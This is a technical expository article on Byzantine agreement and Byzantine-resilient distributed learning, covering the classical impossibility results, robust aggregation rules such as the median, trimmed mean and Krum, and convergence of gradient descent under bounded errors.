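# Byzantine agreement and Byzantine-resilient learning: what is easier and what is harder

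## The two problems and their basic results

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing in which several machines on a network must agree on one value, although some of them may be faulty or under an attacker's control. Byzantine-resilient learning considers the same threat in machine learning, where the machines train one model together and some of them may send false results. Byzantine agreement dates from around 1980 and has a mature theory, with exact limits on what any protocol can do. Byzantine-resilient learning dates from the mid-2010s and takes much of its vocabulary from the older problem.

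In both fields, a Byzantine node is a machine that may behave in any way. It can crash, send garbage, follow the protocol for an hour and then stop, collude with other Byzantine nodes, or send different values to different neighbours. The remaining nodes are honest, which means only that they run the prescribed program correctly. There are n nodes, of which at most f are Byzantine and h are honest. The honest nodes are given n and f but not the identities of the Byzantine nodes, and a protocol can succeed without identifying them.

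### The generals problem

To build a reliable computer from unreliable parts, engineers usually run the same calculation on several processors and take a majority vote over the outputs. The vote works only if all the working processors start from the same input. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examined how a single faulty component can break that condition. For example, a faulty radar can report different positions to different processors. Connecting every processor to the same wire doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty unit can put a marginal voltage on the wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The processors therefore have to exchange the values they received, and some of the processors may be faulty too.

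The paper presents this as a story. Lamport later explained that he had learned from the fame of Dijkstra's dining philosophers how much attention a story attracts. The divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and each division has its own general. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors. A commanding general sends his n − 1 lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

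If every general has an opinion of his own, each takes a turn as commander and sends his opinion round. All loyal generals then hold the same list of n opinions, and any fixed rule, such as a majority vote, gives them the same plan. Many later works start from this version, in which each node has its own input, and call it consensus. The textbook chapter *Consensus*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, sets three conditions:

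- Agreement: all honest nodes output the same value.
- Validity: if all honest nodes have the same input, they output that value.
- Termination: every honest node produces its output within a finite number of rounds.

Any two of these conditions are easy to meet without the third. Nodes that always output 0 agree and terminate, and nodes that output their own inputs satisfy validity and terminate. Validity applies only when all honest nodes have the same input. With two possible values, this is enough to ensure that the output is some honest node's input, but with more than two it isn't. For example, if the honest inputs are 1, 2 and 2, the definition permits an output of 7.

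### Why a third is too many

The number of Byzantine nodes a protocol can tolerate depends on the network. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, so nodes can work in rounds and detect when an expected message is missing. Suppose also that a receiver always knows which node sent a message, but a node can misreport what it heard from others. Lamport and colleagues proved that the generals problem then has a solution exactly when n > 3f (leaving aside the trivial case of two generals).

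Suppose one of three generals is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, since his commander is loyal. In the second case, the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as in the first case, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning with the orders exchanged, Lieutenant 2 retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

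Lamport and colleagues advised readers to be suspicious of this argument, although its conclusion is right, because informal reasoning about such protocols so often goes wrong. The rigorous proof in *Consensus* sets up the confusion systematically. Suppose a protocol worked for three nodes, A, B and C, when one of them is Byzantine. Make two copies of each node and connect the six in a ring, A₀, B₀, C₀, A₁, B₁, C₁ and back to A₀. Each node then has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, as it would in the three-node system. Give the copies with index 0 input 0 and the copies with index 1 input 1, and run the protocol.

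No machine in the ring is faulty, but any two neighbours, such as A₀ and B₀, receive exactly the messages they would receive in a three-node system whose third member was Byzantine and imitated the rest of the ring. The protocol must therefore work for them, so each pair of neighbours outputs the same value, and hence all six machines do. But validity forces A₀ and B₀ to output 0, because both have input 0, and forces A₁ and B₁ to output 1, because both have input 1. This is a contradiction, so no such protocol can exist.

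Larger systems reduce to the three-node case. Suppose a protocol tolerated f Byzantine nodes in a system of at most 3f nodes. Three machines could run it by each simulating up to f nodes, and one Byzantine machine would then corrupt at most f simulated nodes. This would give the three machines a protocol that tolerates one Byzantine machine, which the ring argument rules out.

With a fourth general, agreement is possible despite one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he holds. If a loyal commander sent "attack" and one lieutenant lies about it, each loyal lieutenant still holds two "attack" orders. If the commander is the traitor and sends two "attack" orders and one "retreat", the three loyal lieutenants all hold the same three orders and all attack. For larger f, Lamport and colleagues repeat the exchange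 recursively, and the number of messages grows rapidly. Ten generals with three traitors among them may need 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages for a single order. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, gave protocols whose message count grows only as a power of n.

If every general signs his messages and nobody can forge a signature, traitors cannot misreport another general's order, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who sends two different orders by comparing the signed copies. Lamport and colleagues gave a protocol with signatures that spreads a commander's order consistently with any number of traitors. Nodes that vote on their own inputs still need an honest majority, n > 2f, because otherwise the Byzantine nodes can outvote the rest. Lamport and colleagues also showed that without signatures, the bound n > 3f holds even when lieutenants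 need only approximate agreement, for instance on a time of attack to within ten minutes. So tolerating inexact values does not automatically allow learning to tolerate more Byzantine nodes.

### How long agreement takes

Dolev and Strong also proved that when n > f + 1, no deterministic protocol on a synchronous network can always finish in f rounds, with or without signatures, and that f + 1 rounds are enough with signatures. The lower bound holds even if faulty nodes only crash.

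The proof shows that an adversary can keep the outcome open by crashing one node per round. It starts from a run in which all inputs are 0, so the output must be 0, and changes the inputs to 1 one at a time until the output must be 1. At some point, changing the input of a single node p switches the output. If p crashes before it sends anything, no other node can tell which input it had, so the runs before and after that change now end alike, and in one of them the crash has changed the result. Next, suppose p instead crashes partway through round 1, after its message has reached only some of the nodes. If recipients are added one at a time, adding some node q switches the output. If q then crashes at the start of round 2, no other node can tell whether it received p's message, so the outcome now depends on q as it did on p. The adversary can continue like this until it has no crashes left.

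The adversary has to crash nodes gradually to force such a long run, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, points out. Random choices by the nodes make a long run exponentially unlikely, though still possible, and randomised protocols finish in constant expected time.

All this assumes that nodes can recognize a silent node as faulty. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but delays have no bound, so a node that hears nothing from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is slow. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network, even about a single bit and even if at most one node may crash.

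A state of the system is bivalent if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. Some starting state is bivalent, by much the same argument about changing inputs one at a time. The core of the proof is a lemma about delays, which says that for any bivalent state and any message e awaiting delivery, the network can deliver other messages before e in such a way that the state is still bivalent after e arrives.

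Suppose the lemma were false. Then there would be two states, separated by a single delivery e′, such that delivering e in the earlier state fixes the outcome at 0 and delivering e in the later state fixes it at 1 (or the reverse). If e and e′ go to different nodes, their order makes no difference, so a system already committed to 0 could still become committed to 1, which is a contradiction. If both go to the same node, suppose that node stops responding. The others have to decide without it, since they cannot tell whether it has crashed. But the node may only have been slow. When it resumes, after the others have decided, delivering e alone leads to one outcome and delivering e′ and then e leads to the other, which is again a contradiction. By the lemma, the network can eventually deliver every message and still keep the nodes undecided forever.

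This theorem concerns the worst case, and Fischer and colleagues said that it does not make agreement hopeless in practice. They pointed to models with more realistic timing and to weaker goals, such as termination with probability 1.

### From one decision to a running service

A bank or a file server makes a long series of decisions, and state machine replication is the standard way to build such a service on top of agreement. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, treats the service as a deterministic program that handles requests one at a time. Honest copies of the program that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order always give the same answers. With 2f + 1 copies, the majority answer is right even if f copies are Byzantine. To get the same requests in the same order, the honest copies need an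 agreement protocol, which is the difficult part and may require more than 2f + 1 copies.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, made the approach fast enough for everyday use. Their replicated file system ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. The system needs n > 3f even though its messages are signed, because the network is asynchronous. A node cannot wait for more than n − f replies, since f nodes may never answer. But the silent nodes may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies may come from Byzantine nodes. The honest replies must outnumber those, so n − 2f > f. Honest replicas never diverge, however long the delays. The system needs a timing assumption only to keep making progress, and that assumption puts it outside the scope of the theorem of Fischer and colleagues.

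Nearly all of this theory treats values as labels. The protocols test values for equality, count them and pass them on, but don't use the distances between them, such as the fact that 7 is closer to 8 than to 800. These distances matter a great deal in learning.

### Training by gradient descent

A machine-learning model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A loss function Q(θ) measures how badly the model performs on the training data with those parameters, and training is a search for a θ with low loss. The gradient ∇Q(θ) collects the slopes of the loss in all d directions and points where the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way:

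θ ← θ − η ∇Q(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. For a model with one parameter and the loss Q(θ) = θ²/2, the gradient is θ. With η = 0.1 and starting from θ = 10, the updates give 9, then 8.1, and so on towards the minimum at 0.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass over all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses an estimate from a random sample, which takes much less computation and is correct on average. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey by Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, describes data parallelism, a common way to spread the work over several machines. Every machine holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own part of the data.

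*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) adds Byzantine workers to this setting. A trusted server, assumed never to fail, sends the current θ to n workers. Each honest worker draws a sample and returns a stochastic gradient. The server combines the n returned vectors with an aggregation rule F and makes the update θ ← θ − η F(V₁, …, Vₙ). The honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient. Up to f workers are Byzantine. They know F, see what the honest workers have sent, and can then return any vectors. The model is deliberately pessimistic, since in practice a Byzantine worker may be just a stalled process or a machine with a biased sample of the data.

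Blanchard and colleagues explain why state machine replication is a poor fit for Byzantine-resilient learning. The machines could agree on a sample of data and each compute the same update from it, but then every machine does all of the work, which defeats the purpose of having several. Alternatively, they could agree on an update that one of them proposes. They would all adopt the same vector, but the proposer may be Byzantine, and the others cannot check that the vector came from real data. Exact agreement is also slow. With 100 nodes of which 33 may be Byzantine, a deterministic protocol needs 34 rounds in the worst case, so a training run that agreed exactly on each of 10,000 updates could need 340,000 rounds.

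### One Byzantine worker defeats any average

The usual aggregation rule is the mean. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make the mean come out as any vector it wants, and that the same is true of every weighted sum. Let

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with fixed weights, none of them zero, and let U be any vector at all. If worker n is Byzantine, it sends

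Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the formula for F makes the last term U minus all the honest terms. The honest terms then cancel, so F = U. The proof works in any dimension.

Suppose that ten workers estimate the slope of a loss with one parameter, and that the nine honest ones send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1. A Byzantine worker that wants the server to use −5 sends −59, and the mean is (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because among 1,000 workers with the same honest average, the attacker can send −5,999. In the earlier example with Q(θ) = θ²/2, an attacker that always steers the mean to −θ moves the parameter from 10 to 11, then to 12.1, and further from the minimum at every step. An attacker that cannot see the other vectors cannot set the mean exactly, but it can still make the mean useless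 by sending a single enormous vector.

The server could save itself by giving the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, if only it knew which worker that was. Since it does not, the rule has to be nonlinear, so that the influence of a vector depends on how it compares with the others. Three simple rules of this kind recur throughout the literature:

- The coordinate-wise median takes, in each of the d coordinates separately, the median of the n numbers received.
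- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest numbers in each coordinate and averages the remaining n − 2f.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the n vectors (the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, which is why one remote vector drags it so far).

The median of the ten numbers above is 1.0, and so is the geometric median, since the two are the same in one dimension. The trimmed mean with f = 1 discards −59 and 1.3 and gives about 0.96. Blanchard and colleagues note that when n > 2f, the median of n numbers always lies between two honest ones, since the Byzantine numbers are too few to fill either half of the list. They add that extending this to vectors is not trivial, and propose Krum, a rule that selects one of the n vectors by its distance to its nearest neighbours.

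The condition here is n > 2f, whereas the Byzantine generals problem required n > 3f. The weaker condition depends on the trusted server, not on the use of gradients. A Byzantine worker in this model sends one vector to one server, so it cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients, as the three-general argument requires. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replicating the server to remove it as a single point of failure, but the replicas would then need to reach agreement.

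Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, remarks that Byzantine optimisation can be considered a special case of Byzantine consensus. Both problems have the same fault model, in which up to f of n machines may do anything, but their values and goals differ. In Byzantine agreement, generals choose once between attack and retreat, and they lose the battle if they split. In Byzantine-resilient learning, workers hold vectors of d numbers, and Blanchard and colleagues already put d at up to hundreds of billions in 2017. A slightly wrong vector in one round is acceptable if the loss is low at the end of training. The question is which limits on agreement still apply when the value is a gradient and the goal is a good model, and which new difficulties come from the number of coordinates and from honest workers whose data differ.

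## What counts as a correct output

The validity condition of classical agreement applies only when all honest nodes have the same input. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) calls this strong validity, and contrasts it with weak validity, which applies only if, in addition, no node is faulty. Gradients rarely meet either condition, because honest workers compute them from different samples of the data, and with millions of coordinates no two are likely to match. Strong validity then places no limit on the output. In the earlier example, where nine honest slopes ran from 0.6 to 1.3, it would permit an output of −5. Majority voting doesn't help either, because every vector gets one vote, including the Byzantine ones.

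Stricter classical conditions don't fit gradients any better. The simplest would require the output to be some node's proposal. But a Byzantine node can propose different values to different recipients, so it may not have a single proposal, as *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) points out. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) requires the output to be the input of an honest node. No rule can guarantee that for gradients, because if all n vectors differ, whichever one the rule selects may have come from a Byzantine worker. An honest node's input would also be a poor target, since a single honest gradient is much noisier than the average of all the honest gradients.

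Another option is external validity, where the output must pass a test that any node can apply, such as whether a payment carries a valid signature. According to *Make Every Word Count* (2022), external validity requires only n > f, whereas unanimity requires n > 2f. For a gradient, the test would be whether the vector is the slope of the loss on real data, and the obvious way to check is to recompute it. Blanchard and colleagues described this dilemma between repeating all the work and accepting unchecked updates. Most of the field accepts them and tries to limit the harm they can do. A smaller body of work tries to make repetition or checking practical.

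### Why half is the limit with a trusted server

With a trusted server and a synchronous network, validity is the only condition left to ensure. Agreement is trivial because all honest workers receive the same θ from the server. Termination is also easy, since the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model treats a missing vector as zero and continues.

Validity alone requires n > 2f, by a symmetry argument. Suppose two of four workers are Byzantine. In every round, workers 1 and 2 send θ − 1, the gradient of the loss (θ − 1)²/2, and workers 3 and 4 send θ + 1, the gradient of (θ + 1)²/2. The right answer is θ = 1 if workers 1 and 2 are the honest ones, and θ = −1 if workers 3 and 4 are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it ends at the same θ, which is at least 1 away from one of the two answers. More rounds don't help, and neither do random choices by the server, because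 they have the same probabilities in both cases. Moving the two minima further apart makes the error arbitrarily large.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya treat this problem for general loss functions in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021). They also note that nodes without a server can simulate one using Byzantine broadcast, but only if n > 3f.

The argument assumes that the server has no information of its own. Some methods break the symmetry by giving the server a small clean dataset, which it uses to score the workers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) leaves such methods out of its analysis because clean data is often unavailable.

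### Closeness to the honest mean

In one respect, learning is easier than the generals' problem. El Mhamdi writes in the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning* that "we know what we should agree on", namely the gradient of a cost function. An estimate of a gradient can be nearly right, whereas an order to attack either is the commander's order or isn't.

Blanchard and colleagues gave an early definition of "nearly right". If g is the true gradient and F the output, they require

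⟨𝔼F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90°, together with limits on how widely F can vary. On average, then, a step against F goes downhill. The trouble is that whether a rule meets this condition depends on the state of training. The guarantee for Krum, their own rule, holds only while the noise in the honest gradients is small compared with g, and near a minimum g shrinks to zero.

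Later definitions concern only the list of vectors that the server receives. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, limited the distance between the output and the honest mean to λ times the greatest distance between two honest vectors. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the greatest distance with the variance, which gives a sharper measure. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every subset S of n − f of them,

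‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖².

Here x̄_S is the mean of the subset, and the expression multiplied by κ is the subset's variance, the average squared distance from that mean. The inequality has to hold for every subset of n − f vectors because the server can't identify the honest subset.

If n − f of the inputs equal v, their variance is zero and the output must be v, so every (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies classical unanimity. The permitted error grows as the honest vectors spread out. Farhadkhani and colleagues call the corresponding property of their definition a sanity check, since without noise the rule reduces to a majority vote. Unlike the convex validity condition for agreement on vectors, (f, κ)-robustness does not require the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs.

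The earlier example illustrates the inequality. Nine of its ten numbers are honest slopes, with mean 1 and variance 0.04. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives 0.9625, a squared error of 0.0014, which is 0.035 times the variance. The plain mean gives −5, a squared error of 36, which is 900 times the variance. More extreme attacks can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so the plain mean is not robust for any κ.

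But the server can't rule out that the worker that sent −59 is honest and the one that sent 1.3 is Byzantine. In that case, the honest vectors are the nine other than 1.3, which have mean −5.7 and variance 355. The squared distance from the trimmed mean to their mean is 44.4, so the ratio of squared distance to variance is now 0.125.

### The best possible κ

No rule for ten workers with f = 1 can have a κ below 0.125. Allouah and colleagues proved that in general

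κ ≥ f / (n − 2f).

Suppose that n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. The workers that sent 0 could be the honest group, and their variance is zero, so the output must be 0. But the honest group could also consist of all f workers that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. That group has mean f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the squared error of the output is f²/(n − f)², which is f/(n − 2f) times the variance. The example also shows why n must exceed 2f, because otherwise some group of n − f workers would all have sent 1, and the output would have to be both 0 and 1.

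With three workers, one of them Byzantine, the bound is κ ≥ 1, and the median achieves κ = 1. If the three numbers are a ≤ b ≤ c, the median is b. If a and b are honest, the squared error of b from their mean and their variance are both (b − a)²/4, so the ratio is 1. The same holds if b and c are honest. If a and c are honest, b lies between them and is no farther from their mean than they are, so the ratio is at most 1.

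This carries over to vectors if the server takes the median of each coordinate separately. Squared distances and variances are both sums over the coordinates, so a κ that holds in each coordinate also holds for the whole vector. κ therefore does not grow with d, although the variance it multiplies adds up over all d coordinates.

For larger n, most exact values of κ are unknown, but there are bounds on both sides. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, defined κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule and showed that some upper bounds in the literature, which researchers had thought tight, were loose. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the best Krum scores instead of keeping only one, and practitioners tend to prefer it. For ten workers and f = 1, the formulas of Allouah and colleagues and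 of Bareilles and colleagues give these values:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, averaging nine vectors | 0.5 | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 0.8 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 0.8 | 6.56 |

The medians and Krum do badly when the honest vectors form two groups. If four honest workers send −1, five send +1 and the Byzantine worker also sends +1, all these rules output 1, while the honest mean is 0.11. Adding honest workers doesn't fix this. With one Byzantine worker among 1,000, the same construction shows that κ* is at least 0.998 for these rules, while the general lower bound is 0.001. A median does much better when the honest gradients are scattered around a single centre.

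Allouah and colleagues proposed a remedy called nearest-neighbour mixing. The server first replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself, and then applies the usual rule. This changes a coefficient of κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For the median with 1,000 workers, one of them Byzantine, this bound is about 0.04.

The server also has to choose a value for f, and overestimating it raises the lower bound on κ. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that if a server prepares for f̂ Byzantine workers when only f exist, its κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With ten workers, one of them Byzantine, this bound is 0.8 for a server that prepares for four Byzantine workers and 0.125 for a server that prepares for one.

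### Voting on repeated gradients

All these rules accept an error proportional to the spread of the honest vectors. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) removes the spread by dividing the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and giving every member of a group the same data. The honest members of a group return the same vector, and at most f members can be Byzantine, so that vector has a majority. The server adds up the groups' majority vectors. Fifteen workers with f = 2, for example, form three groups of five.

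The result is exactly the update the workers would have produced without an attack, so any proof that ordinary training converges still applies. This is consistent with the lower bound on κ, because the honest vectors within a group have zero variance, which makes κ times the variance zero.

Chen and colleagues proved that exact recovery requires at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient, however the workers encode their messages. This is because if only 2f workers handle some data point, f of them can send messages consistent with one gradient and the other f can send messages consistent with a different one, and either half could be Byzantine.

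Replication requires a lot of extra computation when the number of Byzantine workers grows with the system. If a tenth of the workers may be Byzantine, a system with 100 workers needs 21 copies of each gradient and gets through the data about 4.8 times as fast as one machine. With 1,000 workers it needs 201 copies and the speed-up is 5.0, so the extra 900 machines make it only slightly faster. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues let up to 7 of 15 workers be Byzantine, and at 7 every worker has to process the whole batch. El Mhamdi describes replicating the workers as overkill in his slides.

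With a small, fixed number of Byzantine workers, the measured slowdown was more bearable. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on 45 workers, five of which sent a constant vector instead of a gradient. Computing gradients took 20.81 seconds per step with DRACO, compared with 1.64 seconds with plain averaging. But communication took most of the time under plain averaging, so the whole step grew only from about 30 to 68 seconds. With the geometric median, a step took 254 seconds, including 212 for the server to find the median. In another test on a smaller model, training with the geometric median never reached 90% accuracy under an attack that reversed gradients, while DRACO did. These comparisons didn't include rules that need less computation, such as the trimmed mean, and on a faster network the repeated gradient computation would take up a larger share of each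 step.

### Getting honest machines to match

Voting works only if honest copies agree in every bit, but two honest computers can get different results from the same data. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004 at each step, rounds it to 1.00, and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums over thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently.

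If honest copies differ in their last digits, no vector may have a majority, and f identical Byzantine copies could form the largest group of matching vectors. The server could count nearly equal vectors as equal, but then a Byzantine worker can move its vector anywhere within the margin. *OVIG* (2026) describes this weakness in Proof-of-Learning, where a trainer records intermediate states so that a verifier can replay selected updates. Attackers can exploit wide distance margins, especially when each replay covers a long stretch of training.

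*Verde* (2025) instead makes the results identical. Several trainers run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds the step where they diverge and recomputes a small part of it to settle the dispute. One honest trainer is then enough to expose a wrong result, so f + 1 copies can replace 2f + 1. External validity offers the same saving in classical agreement. The method requires honest trainers to always get the same bits, so *Verde* introduces RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations on all hardware. On large matrix multiplications, RepOps took less than 30% longer than standard software.

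*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used RepOps to train an entire language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 training steps on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and get the same result to the last bit. Besides the order of sums, the team had to fix how machines round a multiplication followed by an addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, how they draw random numbers, and the order in which they read the data, whatever the size of the cluster.

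The whole run was about five times slower than an optimised version, a much larger slowdown than for matrix multiplication alone. It would have been larger without 8-bit arithmetic, since the reproducible version was 12 times slower when both versions used 16-bit arithmetic on a single machine with eight GPUs. Voting among machines of one type may not need the whole method, because many frameworks already offer a mode that repeats a computation exactly on the same hardware. The run had no Byzantine workers to outvote. Auditors can detect a false step afterwards, and Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

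Occasional checks during training take less computation than repeating every step. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a GPU computes the gradients, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them at secretly chosen steps. This environment is a protected part of a processor that the GPU's operator can't tamper with. If the two results differ by more than a tolerance, training stops. If a random 5% of steps are checked, a worker that cheats on 100 steps has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, but one that cheats once has a 95% chance. Rare cheating matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Spot checks would therefore work best alongside an aggregation rule that limits the influence of any single vector, though errors within the tolerance would still pass the checks.

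Repetition and replay also require someone other than the worker to have its data. Hospitals that train a model together without sharing patient records can't recompute each other's gradients, so their server has to compare vectors that differ even when every hospital is honest. Even where the data can be copied, exact recovery may not be worth the extra computation. Chen and colleagues observed that slightly inexact updates often do no noticeable harm, and left open whether approximate recovery would tolerate more faults or need less computation.

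## Why a smooth loss tolerates an inexact gradient

A robust aggregation rule returns the true gradient plus some error. How much the error matters depends on the shape of the loss. The usual assumption is that the loss is L-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved in parameter space. For Q(θ) = θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so L = 1. On a smooth loss, the gradient at one point predicts the loss nearby fairly well, so a short step in roughly the right direction reduces the loss.

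### The descent inequality

Let g = ∇Q(θ) be the true gradient, and suppose that the server uses g + e instead. The error e may come from honest workers' noise, from Byzantine workers or from both. Smoothness implies that for any new point θ′,

Q(θ′) ≤ Q(θ) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The inner product is the change that the slope predicts, and the last term limits how far the loss can rise above that prediction. The server's step is θ′ − θ = −η(g + e), so

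Q(θ′) − Q(θ) ≤ −η⟨g, g + e⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g + e‖².

If the step size η is at most 1/L, then Lη² ≤ η, and the right-hand side is at most

(η/2)(‖g + e‖² − 2⟨g, g + e⟩).

Adding and subtracting ‖g‖² turns the bracket into ‖(g + e) − g‖² − ‖g‖², which is ‖e‖² − ‖g‖². Hence

Q(θ′) − Q(θ) ≤ (η/2)(‖e‖² − ‖g‖²).

The loss therefore falls whenever the error is shorter than the gradient, whichever way the error points. *Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) proves the same inequality with an extra term for random noise, and starts all its convergence proofs from it. Smoothness does not relax the condition n > 2f, because no aggregation rule can limit the error e when n ≤ 2f.

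Suppose four workers estimate the slope of Q(θ) = θ²/2, and the server takes a gradient step using the median of their estimates, with step size η = 0.1. At θ = 10, the honest workers send 9.5, 10 and 10.5, and a Byzantine worker sends −1,000. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, here 9.5 and 10, so the server uses 9.75 and moves θ to 9.025. An exact gradient would have moved it to 9. The estimate differs from the true gradient of 10 by 0.25, and the loss falls from 50 to 40.7.

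At θ = 0.1, with the same noise, the honest workers send −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and the Byzantine worker again sends −1,000. The median is −0.15, so θ moves to 0.115, away from the optimum at 0. The median's error is still 0.25, which is now larger than the true gradient of 0.1.

### Where progress stops

If the noise and the attack stay the same, the median is always θ − 0.25, and the update is θ ← 0.9θ + 0.025. From any starting point, θ approaches 0.25, where the gradient and the error cancel. The attack has moved the limit from 0 to 0.25, and sending −1,000,000 instead of −1,000 would not move it further.

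For a general smooth loss, the descent inequality limits how large the gradient can remain. Adding it up over T steps, and using the fact that the loss cannot fall below its minimum Q*, gives

average of ‖g‖² ≤ 2(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/(ηT) + average of ‖e‖².

Only the first term on the right shrinks as training goes on. In the example, which starts at θ = 10, it is 1,000/T. After 100,000 steps the right-hand side is 0.01 + 0.0625, so the gradient's size must have been at most 0.27 at some step. The actual run reaches a gradient that small in about 60 steps. The bound is much looser because it has to hold for every smooth loss, including much harder ones.

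The second term is unavoidable in general. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) gives an example in which a fixed error stops training exactly at the limit the bound allows. The paper also separates random noise from bias, which is an error that persists on average. Random noise adds a term proportional to the step size, so the server can reduce it by taking smaller steps, but smaller steps don't reduce bias. In the median example above, the Byzantine worker turns the honest workers' noise into bias because it pulls the median down by 0.25 in every round.

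Errors that shrink along with the gradient are much less of a problem. Ajalloeian and Stich assume that

‖e‖² ≤ m‖g‖² + ζ²

for some m below 1. This divides the bound on the average squared gradient by 1 − m, and ζ² takes the place of the average squared error. If ζ = 0, training still reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, only more slowly. Engineers already rely on this to save bandwidth. Some systems send only the k largest coordinates of the gradient and treat the others as zero. If k is 1% of d, then m can be as high as 0.99, and the guarantee requires up to 100 times as many steps, but the error does not change where training can end up.

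### Why a later round can repair an error

In the generals' problem, a nearly correct decision has no value, and more messages can't help once the battle is lost. A protocol therefore has to get every decision right.

A gradient step is different because the next gradient takes account of the last mistake. The attack at θ = 10 left θ at 9.025 instead of 9. If all later gradients are exact, each step removes 10% of that difference, and after 44 steps less than 1% of it remains. The workers don't need to detect the attack or undo it. They simply compute the slope at the point where the parameters now are. (This assumes that they all receive the same θ. Without a trusted server, the nodes' copies of the model can drift apart.)

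The bound above depends on the average squared error, so an occasional bad round barely changes it. An error of length 10 in one round out of 10,000 adds only 0.01. On a loss with several valleys, however, a single large error can move the parameters from a good valley to a worse one. The gradient will shrink there too, so the bound still holds, but the final loss may be higher.

### The cone condition

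Blanchard and colleagues call their condition for a nearly right output, introduced earlier, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. They derive the angle α geometrically, using a ball of radius r around the tip of g. If r is less than ‖g‖, every vector in the ball lies in a cone around g whose sides make an angle α with g, where sin α = r/‖g‖.

If the gradient has length 10 and the error is at most 0.25, this angle is 1.4°. When the gradient shrinks to length 0.5, the angle is 30°. At 0.25, the same threshold as in the descent inequality, the ball reaches the origin, so the output may be zero and the condition fails. The definition also limits the second, third and fourth moments of F, because a rule whose output is right on average but varies widely could still move the parameters far in a wrong direction.

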